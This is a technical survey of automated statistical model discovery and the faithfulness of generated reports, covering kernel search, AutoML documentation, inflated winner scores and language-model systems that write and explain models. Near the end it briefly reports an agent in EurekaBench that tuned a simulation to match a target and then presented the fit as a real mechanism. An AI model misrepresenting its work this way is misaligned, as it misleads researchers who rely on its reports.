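A system can keep many kernels instead of choosing one, and report how often a feature occurs among them. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) does this with a prior over kernel expressions. A random grammar generates each expression by picking one of five base kernels, each with probability 0.14, or by joining two further expressions through addition (0.135), multiplication (0.135) or a changepoint (0.03).

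A sampler starts from one such expression. It repeatedly cuts out a random part, writes a replacement from the grammar, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours expressions under which the data are more probable. Saad and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the sampler returns each expression with its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data. The probability of a property is then simply the share of sampled expressions that have it:

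p(property | D) ≈ (number of sampled expressions with the property) / n

Of the 60 expressions drawn for the airline series, 95% contained a periodic kernel, 95% contained a linear kernel and 22% contained a changepoint.

These figures are easier to interpret next to the prior. Let q be the probability that the grammar generates an expression without a periodic kernel. Such an expression is either one of the other four base kernels or joins two expressions that both lack a periodic kernel, so q = 0.56 + 0.30q², which gives q = 0.71. The prior probability of a periodic kernel was 29%, and the data raised it to 95%. The same calculation gives a prior probability of 6% for a changepoint. A report that called a changepoint unlikely, at 22%, would be faithful, but it would omit that the data had made a changepoint several times more likely.

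All 60 expressions also contained white noise, but this is uninformative because the example's code adds a white noise term to every expression it generates.

The published code counts a base kernel wherever it occurs in an expression, so its counts also need careful wording. PER × LIN would count as linear, although it describes a cycle of changing amplitude with no trend. WN × PER would count as periodic, although it simplifies to white noise. Applying ABCD's simplification and then checking each term of the sum separately would fix both problems.

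Saad and colleagues tested the method on five real series and a flat line, treating a feature as present if its probability exceeded 50%. The results matched the structure they attributed to every series. This is encouraging, but a test with a single cut-off cannot show whether features given a probability of 70% are present about 70% of the time.

AutoGP, the 2023 system, also keeps a collection of kernels but updates it as data arrive. It draws a set of "particles" from the prior, each with a kernel expression, parameter values and a weight. When a new batch of data arrives, the system multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that particle assigned to the batch. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies the heavier ones and drops lighter ones. It then proposes random changes to the expressions and parameters to search for better structures. The probability of a periodic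 component is the total weight of the particles that contain one, divided by the total weight of all particles.

Suppose AutoGP analysed the retailer's sales and ended with these weights, grouped by structure:

| Structure | Share of weight |
|---|---|
| Trend, cycle with changing swings (model A) | 0.52 |
| Trend, cycle with constant swings | 0.23 |
| Trend, cycle with changing swings, smooth component (model B) | 0.16 |
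| Trend, smooth component | 0.09 |

The probability of a cycle is 0.52 + 0.23 + 0.16, or 91%. The probability that the swings change in size is 68%, and the probability of a smooth component is 25%. ABCD would describe model A and state both the cycle and its changing swings as plain facts about that model. Saad and colleagues show a similar case in which data arrive over time. AutoGP first gives most weight to a straight trend, then divides its weight between constant and changing seasonal swings, and settles on changing swings only after more data arrive. A report written at the middle stage would have to leave out one of the two kinds of swing if it could describe only one model.

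The two kinds of sentence also need different checks. A checker can verify "the selected model contains a periodic component" from the selected kernel alone. Checking "the probability of a periodic component is 91%" requires the whole weighted collection, so the run log has to store it. The basic calculation ignores the period, so to call the cycle yearly, the system would have to count only particles whose period is close to one year.

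A probability of this kind also depends on the prior and on the language of kernels. The weights add up to 100% even if no kernel in the language resembles the process behind the data. AutoGP's main test was forecasting 1,428 monthly economic series. Comparing each method's best result from ten random seeds, AutoGP reduced errors by more than 14% for point forecasts and more than 6% for interval forecasts. Good forecasts make the collection as a whole more credible, but they do not test the probabilities of individual components.

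Other researchers have changed the prior or the task. *Learning Compositional Sparse Gaussian Processes with a Shrinkage Prior* (Tong, Tran and colleagues, 2021) replaces the search with a weighted sum of candidate kernels and a prior that pushes most weights towards zero. Because the prior rarely makes a weight exactly zero, a report based on this method would need a cut-off for deciding which components to mention. *Incremental Structure Discovery of Classification via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) extends AutoGP from predicting numbers to predicting categories.

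### Checking the model against the data

BIC odds and component probabilities compare models with one another, so the best model in a set can score well even if it fits the data poorly. Model checking instead tests whether the data look like something the fitted model would produce.

A posterior predictive check starts with a statistic that matters to the user. For the retailer, this might be the largest fall in sales between consecutive months. The system draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a set of sales figures, and records the largest fall. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. If 4 of 1,000 simulations contain a fall at least as large as the one in the data, the p-value is 0.004, and the report should warn that the model does not account for sudden drops. A "plug-in" version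 uses a single set of fitted parameters instead of draws from the posterior.

The check covers only the chosen statistic. Model A could reproduce average monthly sales perfectly but fail to reproduce sudden falls. Choosing a revealing statistic takes expertise, which some later systems try to get from a language model.

Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, automate the choice. Their test compares real points with points simulated from the fitted model, and searches a large family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the two sets. The size of that difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With x for real points, y for simulated points and k for a kernel that measures how similar two points are (separate from the kernel in the model), one can estimate it from averages over pairs:

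MMD² = mean k(x, x′) − 2 mean k(x, y) + mean k(y, y′)

If the two sets come from the same distribution, real points resemble simulated points about as much as they resemble other real points, and the result is close to zero. The function that attains the maximum, called the witness function, shows where the model puts too many or too few points. A report could therefore describe where the model fails as well as state that it fails.

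Lloyd and Ghahramani illustrate what the test can miss using 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light, two of which are extreme outliers. A normal distribution fitted to all 66 failed clearly, with a p-value below 0.001. When they refitted it without the two outliers and tested it against the full data, the p-value rose to about 0.5, although the new model explains the outliers very badly. The test is sensitive to broad differences between the two sets, and two stray points barely affect it. The witness function also becomes unreliable when the data have many dimensions, a limitation that *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) also notes.

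For time series, the test compared held-out observations with values simulated at the same dates, using the 13 series from the ABCD study. After a correction for multiple tests, it flagged ABCD's model on four series (internet traffic, radio, unemployment and wages). Readers of ABCD's reports on those four series would want to know that the data differ from what the models predict. Linear regression did much worse, with p-values of 0.00 on eleven series.

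Linear regression passed on two series, including the airline series (p = 0.34), although a straight line cannot represent the yearly cycle that dominates any plot of those data. It probably passed because a line with enough noise around it covers roughly the same area as the real points, and the test simulates each month separately, so the regular order of highs and lows has little effect on the result. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a report's description of structure is correct. It also cannot settle the choice between models A and B, since both might pass.

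In the 2019 chapter by Steinruecken and colleagues, the system checks a model after the search has found it, and the example time-series report includes a section on model checking and criticism. The system can produce such criticism for some models, and the report curator may include it depending on the results. If a report has no such section, the reader cannot tell whether the model passed its checks or the system never ran any. A line in every report listing the checks and their p-values, whatever the outcome, would remove the ambiguity.

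## AutoML: reports on a search over prediction pipelines

An AutoML system looks for the pipeline that best predicts one column of a table from the others, such as whether a loan will default. The pipeline's preprocessing steps fill in missing values, turn categories into numbers and rescale columns. Many systems also construct new columns, called features, from the existing ones. The pipeline's settings include the learning algorithm's hyperparameters, which are set before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network. IBM's *AutoAI implementation details* describes a system that tunes the preprocessing to the dataset and algorithm. It chooses the algorithm by trying many candidates on small portions of the data, because training them all on the full dataset would take too much computation.

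ABCD could translate its selected kernel into a few phrases, but an AutoML system may select a weighted blend of several models with dozens of constructed features, which is too complex to describe that briefly. AutoML reports therefore concentrate on scores and on the search. They usually include a leaderboard that ranks pipelines by score, a list of feature importances, and generated documentation. DataRobot's *AI Report*, for example, is a Word document that gives the number of models trained, the top model's cross-validation scores, and a chart of the features with the most impact.

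### The statements in one generated document

H2O.ai sells an AutoML system, Driverless AI, which by default writes a report called an AutoDoc after each experiment. A program fills slots in a template with text and tables from the run. *AutoDoc Custom Template Placeholders*, a page of the official manual, lists the slots, and *Experiment Summary* lists the files that Driverless AI saves with the report. Together, the two documents show what each statement in the report is based on.

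| Kind of statement | Example from an AutoDoc | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical claim | Final model's scores on training, validation and test data | File of final scores |
| Model claim | Type and weight of each model in the final blend | File describing the blend |
| Procedure claim | Whether the system tried transforming the target column, and how | Leaderboard of target transformations |
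| General text | How Driverless AI avoids overfitting "in general" | Nothing in the run |

The general text needs the most care because readers could easily mistake it for a procedure claim when it appears in a report on one experiment. It describes the product, so it can be accurate without showing whether this particular model overfitted.

Some slots can be read as either of two kinds of claim. An AutoDoc indicates whether the system detected a shift between the datasets. This is a procedure claim about a detector and its threshold, but a reader may take it as a conclusion claim that the customers have changed. Feature importances also depend on a convention. When Driverless AI estimates the importance of an original column, it divides the importance of each constructed feature equally among the columns used to build it. In the manual's example, a column called PAY_3 gets 0.92 from a feature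 that uses only that column and a third of 0.90 from a feature that combines three columns, for a total of 1.22. The sum is correct, but nothing in the run showed that the three columns contributed equally.

An AutoDoc contains few explicit conclusion claims, but vendors make such claims for documents of this kind. DataRobot, for example, presents its compliance documentation as evidence that a model suits its business purpose and is "conceptually sound", which no score in a results file can establish.

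According to *Using AutoDoc*, when a user supplies a custom model, the report either omits information that the system cannot access or prints "custom", "unavailable" or "auto" in its place. A printed "unavailable" is much better than an omission because it shows the reader that information is missing. *Experiment Documentation Settings* shows that the full list of experiment settings is off by default. The report is also an editable Word file, so once someone changes the text, it may no longer match the run.

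### The winner's score

The most prominent number in an AutoML report is usually the score of the selected pipeline, and it is usually too high. Suppose that 100 pipelines all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and that each validation score differs from the truth by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A validation set of 1,600 rows gives errors of about this size, because √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1600) = 0.01. The probability that the best score is at most x is

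P(best ≤ x) = Φ((x − 0.80) / 0.01)¹⁰⁰

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average, so the expected best score is 0.80 + 2.51 × 0.01, or about 0.825. There is a 90% chance that the winner scores above 0.82. The report would be faithful, since the pipeline did score that, but its accuracy on new cases is still 0.80.

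The inflation grows slowly with the size of the search:

| Pipelines scored | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.815 |
| 100 | 0.825 |
| 1,000 | 0.832 |

In real searches, pipelines scored on the same rows tend to get the same cases wrong, so their errors are correlated rather than independent. If the errors of every two pipelines have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation, which makes the expected best score 0.8125.

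Pipelines also differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies are normally distributed around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the independent errors are as before. The best score is then about 0.835 on average, and the pipeline that achieves it has an expected true accuracy of about 0.818. On average, half of that pipeline's measured lead over the mean of 0.80 is due to chance.

To correct the score, a reader needs to know how many configurations the system scored, including any it dropped early, and how noisy a single score is. The full set of scores also helps, because if their standard deviation is 0.01 and noise alone would produce that, the leaderboard is no evidence that any pipeline is better than another. The report also has to make clear whether the headline score was used to select the pipeline. DataRobot's report gives the number of models. Driverless AI saves a count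 of models and a table of tuning scores, though in separate files. The AutoDoc prints a standard deviation beside the validation score, but this measures how much the final model's score varies between folds and doesn't correct for the model having been chosen for its high score.

A fresh test set makes the calculation unnecessary. If the system scores only the winner on 1,600 new rows, the expected score is 0.80, and about 95% of the time the score will fall between 0.78 and 0.82. This works only if nobody uses the test score to choose a pipeline, and research agents can break that rule too.

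The distinction is easy to miss in the sample report template from Dataiku, another vendor. The template faithfully states that the test used data on which the candidate models "were not trained". It later says that the user can compare the best-tuned version of each algorithm on the held-out data and select one. If a user compared ten equally good algorithms this way, under the same assumptions as before, the winner's test score would be about 0.815. A reader has to combine the template's two statements to see that the final score may be inflated. The template also calls the selected settings "optimal", though they are only the best of those the system tried.

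In the example with equal pipelines, the inflated score does not make the choice worse, but in other cases a long search can. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) uses the term *overtuning* for selecting a configuration that performs worse on new data because the search optimised noisy validation scores too aggressively. According to *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), the effect may become visible only after the search has tried many configurations, and researchers have not agreed on a remedy. One proposal is to split the data differently for each evaluation.

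### What readers look for

Readers may not notice when the information needed for this correction is absent. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) showed each of 20 students with machine-learning experience two packets of screenshots from IBM's AutoAI. One packet was basic, and the other added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the system constructs features. Average trust was 3.2 out of 5 for the basic packet and 4.1 for the fuller one. Three of the 20 students would have deployed a model after seeing the basic packet, compared with 16 after the fuller one.

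The extra material described the same run, so the models were no better. The students had learned more about the system, which is a good reason to trust it more, but neither feature helps determine whether the winning model's score is inflated.

Drozdal and colleagues also asked the students to rank 27 pieces of information by their importance for trust. Evaluation metrics ranked first. The types of model the system had considered ranked 20th, the division of the data into training and test sets 24th, and the method of hyperparameter search last. So the students cared most about the score and much less about the information they would need to interpret it. The sample was small, and the study measured trust without testing whether anyone could spot a false or incomplete statement. Still, the rankings suggest that a vendor who designed reports around users' stated preferences would put the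 number of pipelines near the end.

### Explaining the hyperparameter search

Some users want to know why the search chose the settings it did. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, studied explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a common search method. It fits a surrogate model, often a Gaussian process, that predicts a pipeline's error from its hyperparameters, and uses the predictions to decide what to try next. A partial dependence plot shows how the predicted error changes with one hyperparameter, averaged over the others:

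m̂(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ m̂(λ, zᵢ)

Here λ is a value of the hyperparameter in question, each zᵢ is a random setting of all the other hyperparameters, and m̂(λ, zᵢ) is the surrogate's prediction for that combination.

The average gives every region of settings equal weight, but the search concentrates on settings that look promising and leaves the rest nearly unexplored, so the surrogate's predictions there are poor. Suppose that larger networks reduce the error by 2 points at low learning rates, where the search did most of its runs. At high learning rates, the surrogate is fitted to only a few runs and wrongly predicts an increase of 6 points. If the two regions are the same size, the plot shows larger networks increasing the error by 2 points, even though they reduce it at the settings that matter.

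Moosbauer and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a confidence band around the curve, based on the surrogate's uncertainty. In their experiments, they computed its variance by averaging the variances of the individual predictions, which makes the band at least as wide as the exact formula would. The second is to divide the space of settings into regions and give the user a separate plot for each, including the one that contains the best configuration. To find the regions, an algorithm tries every possible cut on the other hyperparameters, keeps the one that best groups curves with similar uncertainty, and repeats.

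They tested this on a mathematical function whose true curve they could calculate. Three cuts made the band in the best region up to 37% narrower. The true curve usually became more probable under the estimate, but in some cases where the search had sampled very unevenly, it became slightly less probable because the band was now a little too narrow.

A second test tuned neural networks on 35 classification tasks, with 200 evaluations per search. After six cuts, the bands were 31% to 52% narrower on average, depending on the hyperparameter, and 51% to 62% narrower at the best configuration. The measure of fit to the "true" curve improved by 12% to 25%, although its standard deviation was about as large as the gain or larger. The "true" curve came from a random forest that the researchers had fitted to 2,000 random configurations for each task. In one run on the shuttle dataset, the overall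 plot showed error rising with the maximum number of units in the network, when it actually fell. The plot for the best region was much more reliable, with a band 62% narrower.

These plots are model claims about the surrogate, not the selected pipeline. Moosbauer and colleagues say that the plots show what the AutoML system has learned, and that how accurately they describe the hyperparameters depends on the quality of the surrogate. A caption such as "larger networks reduce the error" omits that condition. Printing the number of evaluations in the region next to the curve would be safer.

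### CAAFE: a tested feature and an untested reason

In the systems described so far, programmers wrote the sentences. In *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023) had a language model invent and explain features. Their system, CAAFE, sends GPT-4 a description of the dataset, the column names and types, the share of missing values and ten sample rows. GPT-4 returns Python code for a new feature and a comment, headed "Usefulness", explaining why the feature should help.

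CAAFE runs the code and trains a classifier with and without the feature on ten random splits of the data. It measures the average change in accuracy and in ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It keeps the feature if the mean of the two changes is above zero. It runs this cycle ten times.

With GPT-4, the average ROC AUC over 14 datasets rose from 0.798 to 0.822, and the score improved on 11 of them. About three quarters of the total gain came from one dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games, where the score rose from 0.699 to 0.954. The average gain over the other 13 datasets was about 0.006.

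CAAFE's validation test checks whether a feature improves the classifier's scores, not whether the stated reason for adding it is correct. That reason appears in the "Usefulness" text, a comment that Python ignores. If someone replaced it with unrelated text, the code would produce the same column, the classifier would get the same scores and CAAFE would make the same decision.

For example, the task in the tic-tac-toe run was to predict whether x had won. GPT-4 proposed counting the ways in which o had won, and wrote that this could help to predict "whether o has won the game or not". Accuracy rose from 0.980 to 1.000 and CAAFE kept the feature. The feature helps because x cannot have won if o has, but GPT-4's explanation was for a different prediction task.

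A reason can also be factually wrong. For a dataset on streptococcal throat infections, GPT-4 combined fever with a runny nose and described both as common symptoms of these infections, but doctors usually treat a runny nose as a sign of a virus. A higher score would not have exposed the mistake, because a classifier can use a feature whether it is associated with a higher or lower chance of infection. Comparing the rate of positive tests in patients with both symptoms to the rate in other patients would at least have tested whether the combination is associated with a higher chance, as GPT-4's reason implies.

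Some reasons are given for effects that may not exist. The threshold is zero, and Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure uses no statistical test. A feature with no real effect therefore has close to an even chance of passing, and if it passes, its confidently worded comment is kept. Hollmann and colleagues also warn that explanations may look logical without being "grounded in reality".

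When Hollmann and colleagues hid the column names and the dataset description from GPT-4, the average ROC AUC fell from 0.822 to 0.800, barely above the score with no new features. This is evidence that meaningful context lets GPT-4 use its knowledge of the subject to create better features overall, but it does not support any particular comment.

The comments can still be useful to a code reviewer. In a small artificial dataset of doctors' and nurses' names, GPT-4 suggested a feature for names ending in "a", and explained that such names might be more common among women and that the professions might have a gender bias. The comment made an objectionable feature easy to spot. A reviewer can learn from the comment what the code is meant to capture, and then decide whether to allow the feature.

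Driverless AI users can now ask a language model to summarize a finished experiment. The feature, described in *Enterprise h2oGPTe Integration*, is off by default. The page doesn't describe any step that checks the summary against the experiment's files. Such a check could catch an invented score, but a summary can match the files and still be wrong. In the example with 100 equal pipelines, "the model is 82.5% accurate" would match the validation file but overstate the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

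## Language models that write and criticise statistical models

*Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) introduces BoxLM, a system in which a language model writes the whole statistical model, whereas CAAFE asks for one feature at a time. BoxLM automates Box's loop, the statistician's cycle of building, fitting, criticising and revising a model. ABCD's programmers prepared a phrase for every part a model could contain. This is not possible for BoxLM, because its language model can write almost any model that Python code can express, so the text accompanying a BoxLM model is free prose.

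### The propose, fit and criticise loop

BoxLM's models are probabilistic programs, which are short pieces of code that specify how the data could have arisen by chance, with a prior for each unknown quantity. In each round, GPT-4 receives the data as a plot or table, a description of the dataset, the best programs so far and written feedback on them. Its instructions ask it to state hypotheses, write a program, and add comments that link the code to the hypotheses. PyMC, a Python library, then fits each program. The software can score the fit by the expected log predictive density (ELPD), which measures how well the program predicts each observation from the others:

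ELPD = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ)

In a second call, the language model receives the best programs, their scores (higher is better), and the means and variances that the programs predict for the data. The model then writes the feedback for the next round.

| Text | What produces it | What a checker can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameters, score, predicted means and variances | PyMC | Recorded output of the fit |
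| Hypotheses and code comments | Language model, before the fit | The program and its fitted parameters |
| Criticism of the fit | Language model, after the fit | The scores and predictions it received |

As in CAAFE, a wrong or missing comment has no effect on the score. In one test, the researchers simulated numbers of prey (b) and predators (c) from a standard ecological model with one change, an exponent of 0.95:

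db/dt = αb − βbc

dc/dt = −γc + δbc^0.95

BoxLM started from the standard model, and one of its published proposals was

db/dt = αb(1 − b/κ) − βbc / (1 + ψb)

dc/dt = −γc + δbc − εc²

The comments describe two hypotheses, a limit κ on the number of prey and a saturation effect ψ in predation. Both terms are in the program, so the comments describe them faithfully, but the simulation contained neither mechanism. Its exponent slightly lowered the growth rate per predator as predators became more numerous. The program's term −εc² has a similar effect, and is the only added term without a comment in the published code. BoxLM's programs still predicted held-out data better than the standard model did, so their success was not evidence for the two mechanisms in the comments.

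Background knowledge can distort both a model and the report on it. Given a description of the data as counts of peregrine falcons, BoxLM chose logistic growth, the textbook curve for a population rising towards a limit. That curve cannot represent the fall in numbers at the start of the record. On a simulated version of the data, BoxLM's program scored worse with the description (ELPD −179) than without it (−136), when it used a fourth-degree polynomial. An expert's program scored −130. A report of logistic growth would have described the worse model faithfully, and an ecologist would probably have found it more convincing than a report of a polynomial.

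Overall, BoxLM matched the expert programs on 9 of 12 comparisons, which covered four datasets, simulated versions of them, and simulated versions without descriptions.

### CriticAL: a test behind each criticism

No step in BoxLM checks whether a criticism is true. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by requiring a test for every criticism. A language model receives the program and a description of the dataset, but neither the data nor the predictions. It writes a Python function that turns a dataset into one number, the test statistic T. The software then runs a posterior predictive check, in which the p-value is the share of datasets simulated from the fitted model whose T is at least as large as that of the real data. It applies a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of statistics tried, and keeps the criticisms whose corrected value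 is below a cutoff. In a separate call, the language model puts each result into words.

Suppose a statistical model predicts the level of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses from local uranium alone, and the language model proposes 20 statistics. One is the average basement reading minus the average first-floor reading. It is 0.70 in the real data but never above 0.25 in 1,000 simulated datasets, because the statistical model does not account for the floor. Its p-value is 0, before and after correction. Another statistic is the highest reading. Thirty simulations equal or exceed the real maximum, so its p-value is 0.03, or 0.60 after correction. The software keeps the criticism about floors and discards the one about the maximum.

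A p-value of 0 here means only that no simulation reached the real value. Multiplying it by 20 leaves it at 0, so the correction has no effect on the findings that look strongest. A common remedy is to add one to the number of simulations that reach the real value and one to the total number. The p-value then becomes 1/1001, or about 0.02 after correction, and the system would need about 2,000 simulations to get the corrected value below a cutoff of 0.01. The published p-value is also one-sided. If the function had subtracted the basement average from the first-floor average, the real value would have been −0.70, below every simulated value. The p-value would have been 1, and the software would have discarded a correct criticism.

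Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on artificial radon data that depended on uranium and floor. They left floor out of the model and added irrelevant columns for county and soil. Of CriticAL's 20 criticisms, five passed a cutoff of 0.01. Four of these correctly identified the missing floor variable, and the fifth was right that the model missed the range of radon values but did not identify the cause. Li and colleagues also gave a language model the data and predictions with a plain prompt asking for discrepancies. Its 20 criticisms recommended generic extensions. When a language model revised the program in response, it often added every available column. Most of CriticAL's criticisms led to targeted revisions, and the main exception was the one about the range.

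This comparison used one artificial dataset and measured which columns the revisions added, so it does not show how often plain prompts invent criticisms. A second experiment, which did not include the plain prompt, measured CriticAL's false alarm rate. It tested correct models and models with a known fault, such as a normal distribution for data with heavier tails. The share of correct models that received a significant criticism stayed close to the cutoff, so a cutoff of 0.05 means about one false alarm in 20 correct models. At the same false alarm rate, CriticAL also found more real faults than standard checks of the mean and variance.

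The p-value is evidence only about the number that the function returns, but the written criticism can go further. One published example reports a p-value of 0.0019 for the variability of radon across floors, then concludes that the model's assumption about floors "across all counties may be too simplistic". The test it describes concerns floors, so the remark about counties is an additional inference. The language model is prompted to say which modelling assumptions the discrepancy calls into question, which encourages such inferences.

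The right cutoff also depends on how someone will use the criticisms. To improve models written by experts, Li and colleagues raised the cutoff to 0.15, and the best revision beat the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of datasets. A loose cutoff makes sense here because a false criticism leads only to a wasted revision. Anyone reporting the same criticisms as significant would need to give the cutoff.

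### BoxingGym: predicting from an explanation

CriticAL tests one criticism at a time, while *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a whole explanation helps a reader make predictions. A "scientist" agent runs ten experiments in a simulated environment and writes an explanation under a length limit. A "novice" agent that has run no experiments then uses the explanation to predict new outcomes.

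The standardised error compares the agent's error with that of always guessing the average outcome. Zero means that the agent did no better than this guess, and negative scores are better. GPT-4o had these average scores over five runs when both agents also received a short description of the environment:

| Environment | Before experiments | Scientist after ten experiments | Novice with explanation |
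|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of a disease | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.08 |
| Peregrine population | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Predators and prey | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Growth of dugongs (sea cows) | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Students' answers to test questions | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| Choices between immediate and delayed rewards | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Survival after mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
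| Signals from hidden sources | 0.30 | 0.59 | 4.75 |
| Judgements of a gambler's emotions | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| Moral dilemmas for self-driving cars | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

The novice did better than the agent with no experiments in five of the ten environments. The gap was large compared with the variation between runs only in the disease, peregrine, and predator-prey environments. In the hidden sources environment, for example, the novice's score of 4.75 has a standard error of 4.51. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) later used seven of the environments but dropped the novice test because its results varied so much.

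Gandhi and colleagues also tested Box's Apprentice, an agent that writes and fits a PyMC program and then explains it. In the disease environment, the Apprentice's own predictions scored −1.02, but the novice that read its explanation scored a worse 0.58. The explanation apparently failed to convey much of what the agent could predict. An explanation that described the shape of the curve but omitted or misstated the fitted infection rate would have this effect.

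### From good predictions to faithful explanations

BoxingGym scores the novice's predictions against the environment, whereas faithfulness is about how well the explanation matches the fitted model. An unfaithful explanation can therefore score well. Suppose the retailer's model forecasts sales of 150 for December 2025, the explanation leads a reader to forecast 141, and actual sales are 140. The reader is off by only 1, but the explanation has misrepresented the model's forecast by 9. A faithful explanation can also score badly. In the mastectomy environment, the scientist's own predictions got worse after its experiments, so a novice who read a perfectly faithful account of its conclusions could well have predicted badly too.

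Scoring the reader against the fitted model's predictions instead would still miss some false descriptions. In the BoxLM study, Li and colleagues found two kinds of model that fitted the dugong data well, a standard growth curve that approaches a maximum length and a polynomial in the logarithm of age, which approaches no limit. If a system selected the polynomial but reported that dugongs grow towards a maximum length, a reader could still match its predictions for the ages in the data. Questions about much older animals would expose the error, because the two curves eventually diverge.

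The reader's prior knowledge is another reason for caution. For the test questions, Box's Apprentice explained that a student's ability and a question's difficulty both affect the answer. Gandhi and colleagues note that GPT-4o already understood this without the fitted model. The explanation may well be faithful, but a reader's good prediction would not show that, because it could come from prior knowledge. In the delayed-rewards environment, GPT-4o's error before any experiment was 0.32 with a description of the environment and 0.96 without one.

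The dugong scores need a different interpretation, because the environment left little room for an explanation to help. The novice's improvement over no experiments, from −0.04 to −0.06, is smaller than its standard error. The starting score was also −0.04 when the researchers removed the description, so knowledge of dugongs does not explain it.

Several controls would make the test more informative. The most basic is to give the same reader the same questions without an explanation, which BoxingGym approximates with its scores before experiments. A stricter control replaces the explanation with one from a version of the environment with different parameters. The replacement has similar vocabulary and length, so if it helps the reader just as much, the benefit came from general information about the topic rather than the specific findings.

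Altering one claim in an explanation tests whether the reader uses it. If an explanation of the retailer's model puts the yearly peak in December, an experimenter can change the month to June and leave everything else the same. The reader's forecasts should change to match. If they do not, the reader's success is not evidence for the claim about the peak.

It also helps to know how well the reader does with a correct explanation. If a reader fails even with a correct explanation, its failure with another explanation is weak evidence against that explanation. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 games whose rules a player has to discover, includes such a control, in which researchers reran Gemini 3.1 Pro with a short description of the rules.

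Even with all these controls, the test covers only claims that affect predictions. The sentence "The system compared three models before choosing this one" doesn't help a reader predict outcomes, so the reader would do equally well if the system had actually compared three hundred. Checking that claim requires the run log.

### Systems from 2026

The results for BoxLM, CriticAL and BoxingGym come from older language models, mostly versions of GPT-4. Newer systems also give the language model a narrower role. In Murphy's Model Discovery Agent (MDA), the language model only proposes candidate models. Numerical code fits them, weights them by how well they account for the data, and chooses the next experiment by how much their predictions of its outcome differ. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (Suwandi, Yin and Murphy, 2026) divides the work similarly for agents that write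 kernels. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) treats the whole search as Bayesian inference, with the language model's proposals defining the prior over programs.

In five BoxingGym environments, MDA predicted as well as or better than Murphy's reimplementation of Box's Apprentice when both used Claude Opus 4.7. Murphy scores predictions and does not require the system to find a unique true mechanism, since different mechanisms can predict similar results. In one of his examples, after 15 experiments on a simulated enzyme reaction, MDA's model was the true rate law multiplied by three extra factors, for a second substrate, the reaction's product and acidity. Its predictions passed the benchmark's accuracy threshold. A faithful report of this model would list three influences that are not in the true law.

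Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, measure this problem directly. They count a "strict recovery" only when the selected formula has the same structure as the true one. Their looser measure, "containment", also counts formulas that include the true one as a special case, as a quadratic includes a straight line. In most tests they hide the variable names and task descriptions, which limits how much the language model can rely on what it knows about the subject.

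They also compared two ways of selecting a formula from twelve candidates that always included the true one. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the true formula in 79.3% of cases, and numerical selection by marginal likelihood did so in 84.8%. Numerical selection raised the rate from 18.5% to 63.0% on BoxingGym tasks but lowered it from 90.0% to 78.6% on NewtonBench, a set of simulated physical laws. Numerical selection gives a report a recorded reason for the choice, but in some domains it may choose the wrong formula more often than the language model would.

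None of this constrains an explanation that a language model writes after the selection. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), if an agent submits a final law without the required explanation, the software accepts the law and then asks for two or three sentences in plain English. Those sentences cannot affect the law, which has already been accepted. They could be accurate, but someone would have to compare them with the law to find out.

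*SciGame* (2026) scores explanations and task success separately, and the two can differ sharply. In one set of tasks with altered laws of nature, GPT-5.6 Terra had an explanation score of 0.815 but a strict success rate of 1.4%. A reader who saw only the explanation score would have greatly overestimated the agent's performance.

Predictive success can mislead too, especially when an agent has tuned its model to produce the right output. For *EurekaBench* (2026), experts reviewed the logs of neuroscience and plasma physics experiments run by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In a task on animal foraging, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the simulation matched a target response, then presented the result as a mechanism. A reader might have predicted the target response perfectly from that explanation, but the experts could see from the log that the match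 came from tuning and so did not establish that the mechanism was real.

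## Kernel Autoresearch: descriptions written before the model is fitted

In Kernel Autoresearch, or KERNAUT, an agent must write a description of its kernel and how it expects the kernel to behave before it can submit any code. Suwandi and colleagues, who built the system, later turned five of these descriptions into short reports, checked them against the tuned kernels, and published what tuning had changed.

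### Kernels written as code

ABCD combined five base kernels by fixed rules. KERNAUT's agents write Python, which can express far more, but most functions of two inputs are not valid kernels. A valid kernel is symmetric, and for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ it satisfies

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0

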